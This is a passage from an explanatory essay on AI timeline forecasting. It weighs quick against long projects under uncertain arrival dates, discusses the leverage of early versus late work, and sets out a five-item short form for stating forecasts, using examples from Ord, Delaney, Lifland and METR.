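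Ord, writing for Forethought, does a similar calculation for a book. It takes about five years to plan a book, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for it to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had hesitated to write an earlier book, *The Precipice*, because AGI might arrive too soon, but there turned out to be enough time. He guesses that when people's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take AI timelines into account.

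The table treats an unfinished project as worthless, which may be too harsh for research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI agents could later take up slow research that people begin now. A critic replied that such research would still be perhaps a tenth as useful if AI arrived early, and that it takes time away from work on today's AI systems. But if an unfinished project keeps even a tenth of its value, then with a median of 3 years the larger project would have to be worth only 2.7 times as much as the quick one, instead of 4.0 times.

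### Where does work do the most good?

The calculation so far assumes that a unit of good is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines *leverage* as a strategy's expected impact if AI arrives at a particular time. To compare strategies, people need to multiply each strategy's leverage in each scenario by the scenario's probability.

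In the leading reply to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter agreed that distributions should be broad, but argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. If AI comes soon, the danger will be greater because fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The commenter expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI takes longer, but thought work aimed at later arrival would be less useful if AI came early. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. These two points fit a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a sigma of about 1, like that in the table's second row.

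This makes it possible to add leverage to the choice between projects. Suppose that good work is worth *L* times as much if AI arrives between two and eight years from now as it is if AI arrives later. Only the quick project can finish in time to benefit. On the commenter's distribution, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives in that period and a 32% chance that it arrives later, so:

- The quick project is worth 0.50*L* + 0.32.
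- The larger project is worth 3 × 0.32 = 0.96.

The quick project is better if *L* is above about 1.3. With a median of 10 years, *L* would have to be above 3.3. If two people agree that early work counts double but have medians of 5 and 10 years, the first should choose the quick project and the second the larger one.

Leverage can be higher if AI arrives late. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum copy of Forethought's note, says that people have neglected the expected value of the future. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future it saves is better. Suppose a project would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if AI arrives early and by one point if it arrives late, but the future would be worth 40 units in the early case and 100 in the late one. The project would then be worth more in the late case (1 unit) than in the early one (0.8 units).

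In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney accepts that this is a reason to focus on later dates, but points out that autocracies, notably China, may be more likely to lead AI development if it takes longer, which would make those futures less valuable. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates slightly stronger overall, and suggests acting on roughly the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. For the invented forecaster, that is about 6 years from now instead of 10.

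Delaney describes this rule as very simplistic, and it can go wrong in the same way as planning around the median. Someone who treated 6 years as a deadline would reject every eight-year project, although each has a 59% chance of finishing in time. Delaney says people should, in theory, weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines. Delaney also thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus more on very early arrival, while high-school students should focus more on later dates.

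Ord agrees that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But some slow work grows over time. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. In the later interview, Ord said that the risk of finishing too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that this reduction hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

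These examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and someone deciding whether to found an organisation has to count the likely failures too. If one founder in ten achieves 50 times as much as they would have with a quick project and the other nine achieve nothing, the average is 5 times. That is well above the 1.6 needed with a median of 10 years, but only slightly above the 4.0 needed with a median of 3 years.

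A slow project also has to suit the world it will finish in. By 2035, the United States will have had at least one more president, different companies may lead in AI, and American export controls may have pushed China to build its own strong chip industry. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans designed for today's circumstances, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments.

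### How much of the curve to give

Forecasters also have to decide how much of their distribution to tell other people. The invented forecaster, speaking at the end of 2026, could choose among these formats:

| Format | What the forecaster would say | What the listener can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | 24% by the end of 2031, 76% by the end of 2046 | How the probability is spread before, between and after those dates |
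| Probability by a date the listener needs | 41% by the end of 2034 | The chance by any other date |
| 80% interval | Between 2029 and about 2063 | Which part of the interval is likeliest |
| Full curve | A graph, or a table of many dates | Nothing about the probabilities |

The second format is best for answering one person with one decision. Someone considering an eight-year project needs only "41% by the end of 2034". A forecaster writing for the public can't know which date each reader cares about, so two or three points are more useful.

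Adamczewski, who reanalysed a survey of AI researchers, recommends reporting that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. He urges people not to reduce the result to the year with a 50% chance. As a simpler version, he suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. But this leaves out the probabilities, so readers could easily miss the 40% chance that the date falls outside this range. His longest version also reports how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of their probabilities of feasibility by 2103 ran from 25% to 100%.

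In everyday conversation, even two numbers may be too many. One reader of Ord's essay told friends that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most of them seemed to find this uselessly vague. Another reader proposed giving the 25% date, the median and the 75% date, as American universities do with the test scores of the students they admit. The first reader thought three numbers would only confuse most people.

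Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean a chance of 2% or 40%. The invented forecaster could say "about one chance in four by the end of 2031, and three in four by the end of 2046", which is almost as brief and much clearer. Testing how ordinary listeners understand each version would be more useful than any of these opinions.

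### A short form for stating a timeline

Whatever the format, probabilities alone are not enough. A short form needs five items:

- the event, and how to tell whether it has happened
- the conditions that the forecaster assumes
- at least two points on the curve, plus the chance of "never" if it is more than tiny
- what the number rests on
- the date of the forecast.

The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues shows what each item is for:

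| Item | Their forecast | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work | Confusing it with an AI that can replace a company's researchers |
| Conditions | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Taking it as a forecast of what will happen whatever governments and companies do |
| Points | 35–65% before 2028 | Taking 2027 as a certainty |
| Basis | Many sources, above all METR's report on Anthropic | Counting the forecast and METR's report as independent evidence |
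| Date | 10 November 2026 | Mistaking an old forecast for a current one |

A vaguer event can be more useful to forecast than a precise one. A critic of Ord's essay asked for milestones that people could measure without argument. Ord replied that a measurable milestone, such as AI being able to replace 99% of remote jobs, requires a second forecast of how it relates to the real deadline for making AI safe. The date of that milestone might also depend on the last few jobs, which people could reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. A forecaster who chooses a vaguer event should at least give examples of what would and wouldn't count.

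The summary at the top of the November forecast gives only one date for TED-AI, but the form requires two points. Two people who both give a 50% chance before 2028 might disagree about the end of 2034, with one giving 60% by then and the other 95%. An eight-year project would have a 40% chance of finishing before TED-AI arrives under the first forecast, but only 5% under the second. Scott Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten avoids this problem by giving AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says the late dates partly reflect a remaining worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

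Readers who know the basis for a forecast can adjust it themselves. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A reader who finds OpenAI's data more convincing can choose a lower figure and expect TED-AI later.

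Forecasters should also say whether a number is a model's output or their own belief. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in January 2026 Lifland put his median for an Automated Coder (AC) about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI a year and a half earlier. Readers who took the model's dates as his would have overestimated the gap he expected between the two milestones by about three years.

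The date a forecast was made matters most when forecasts are changing quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.
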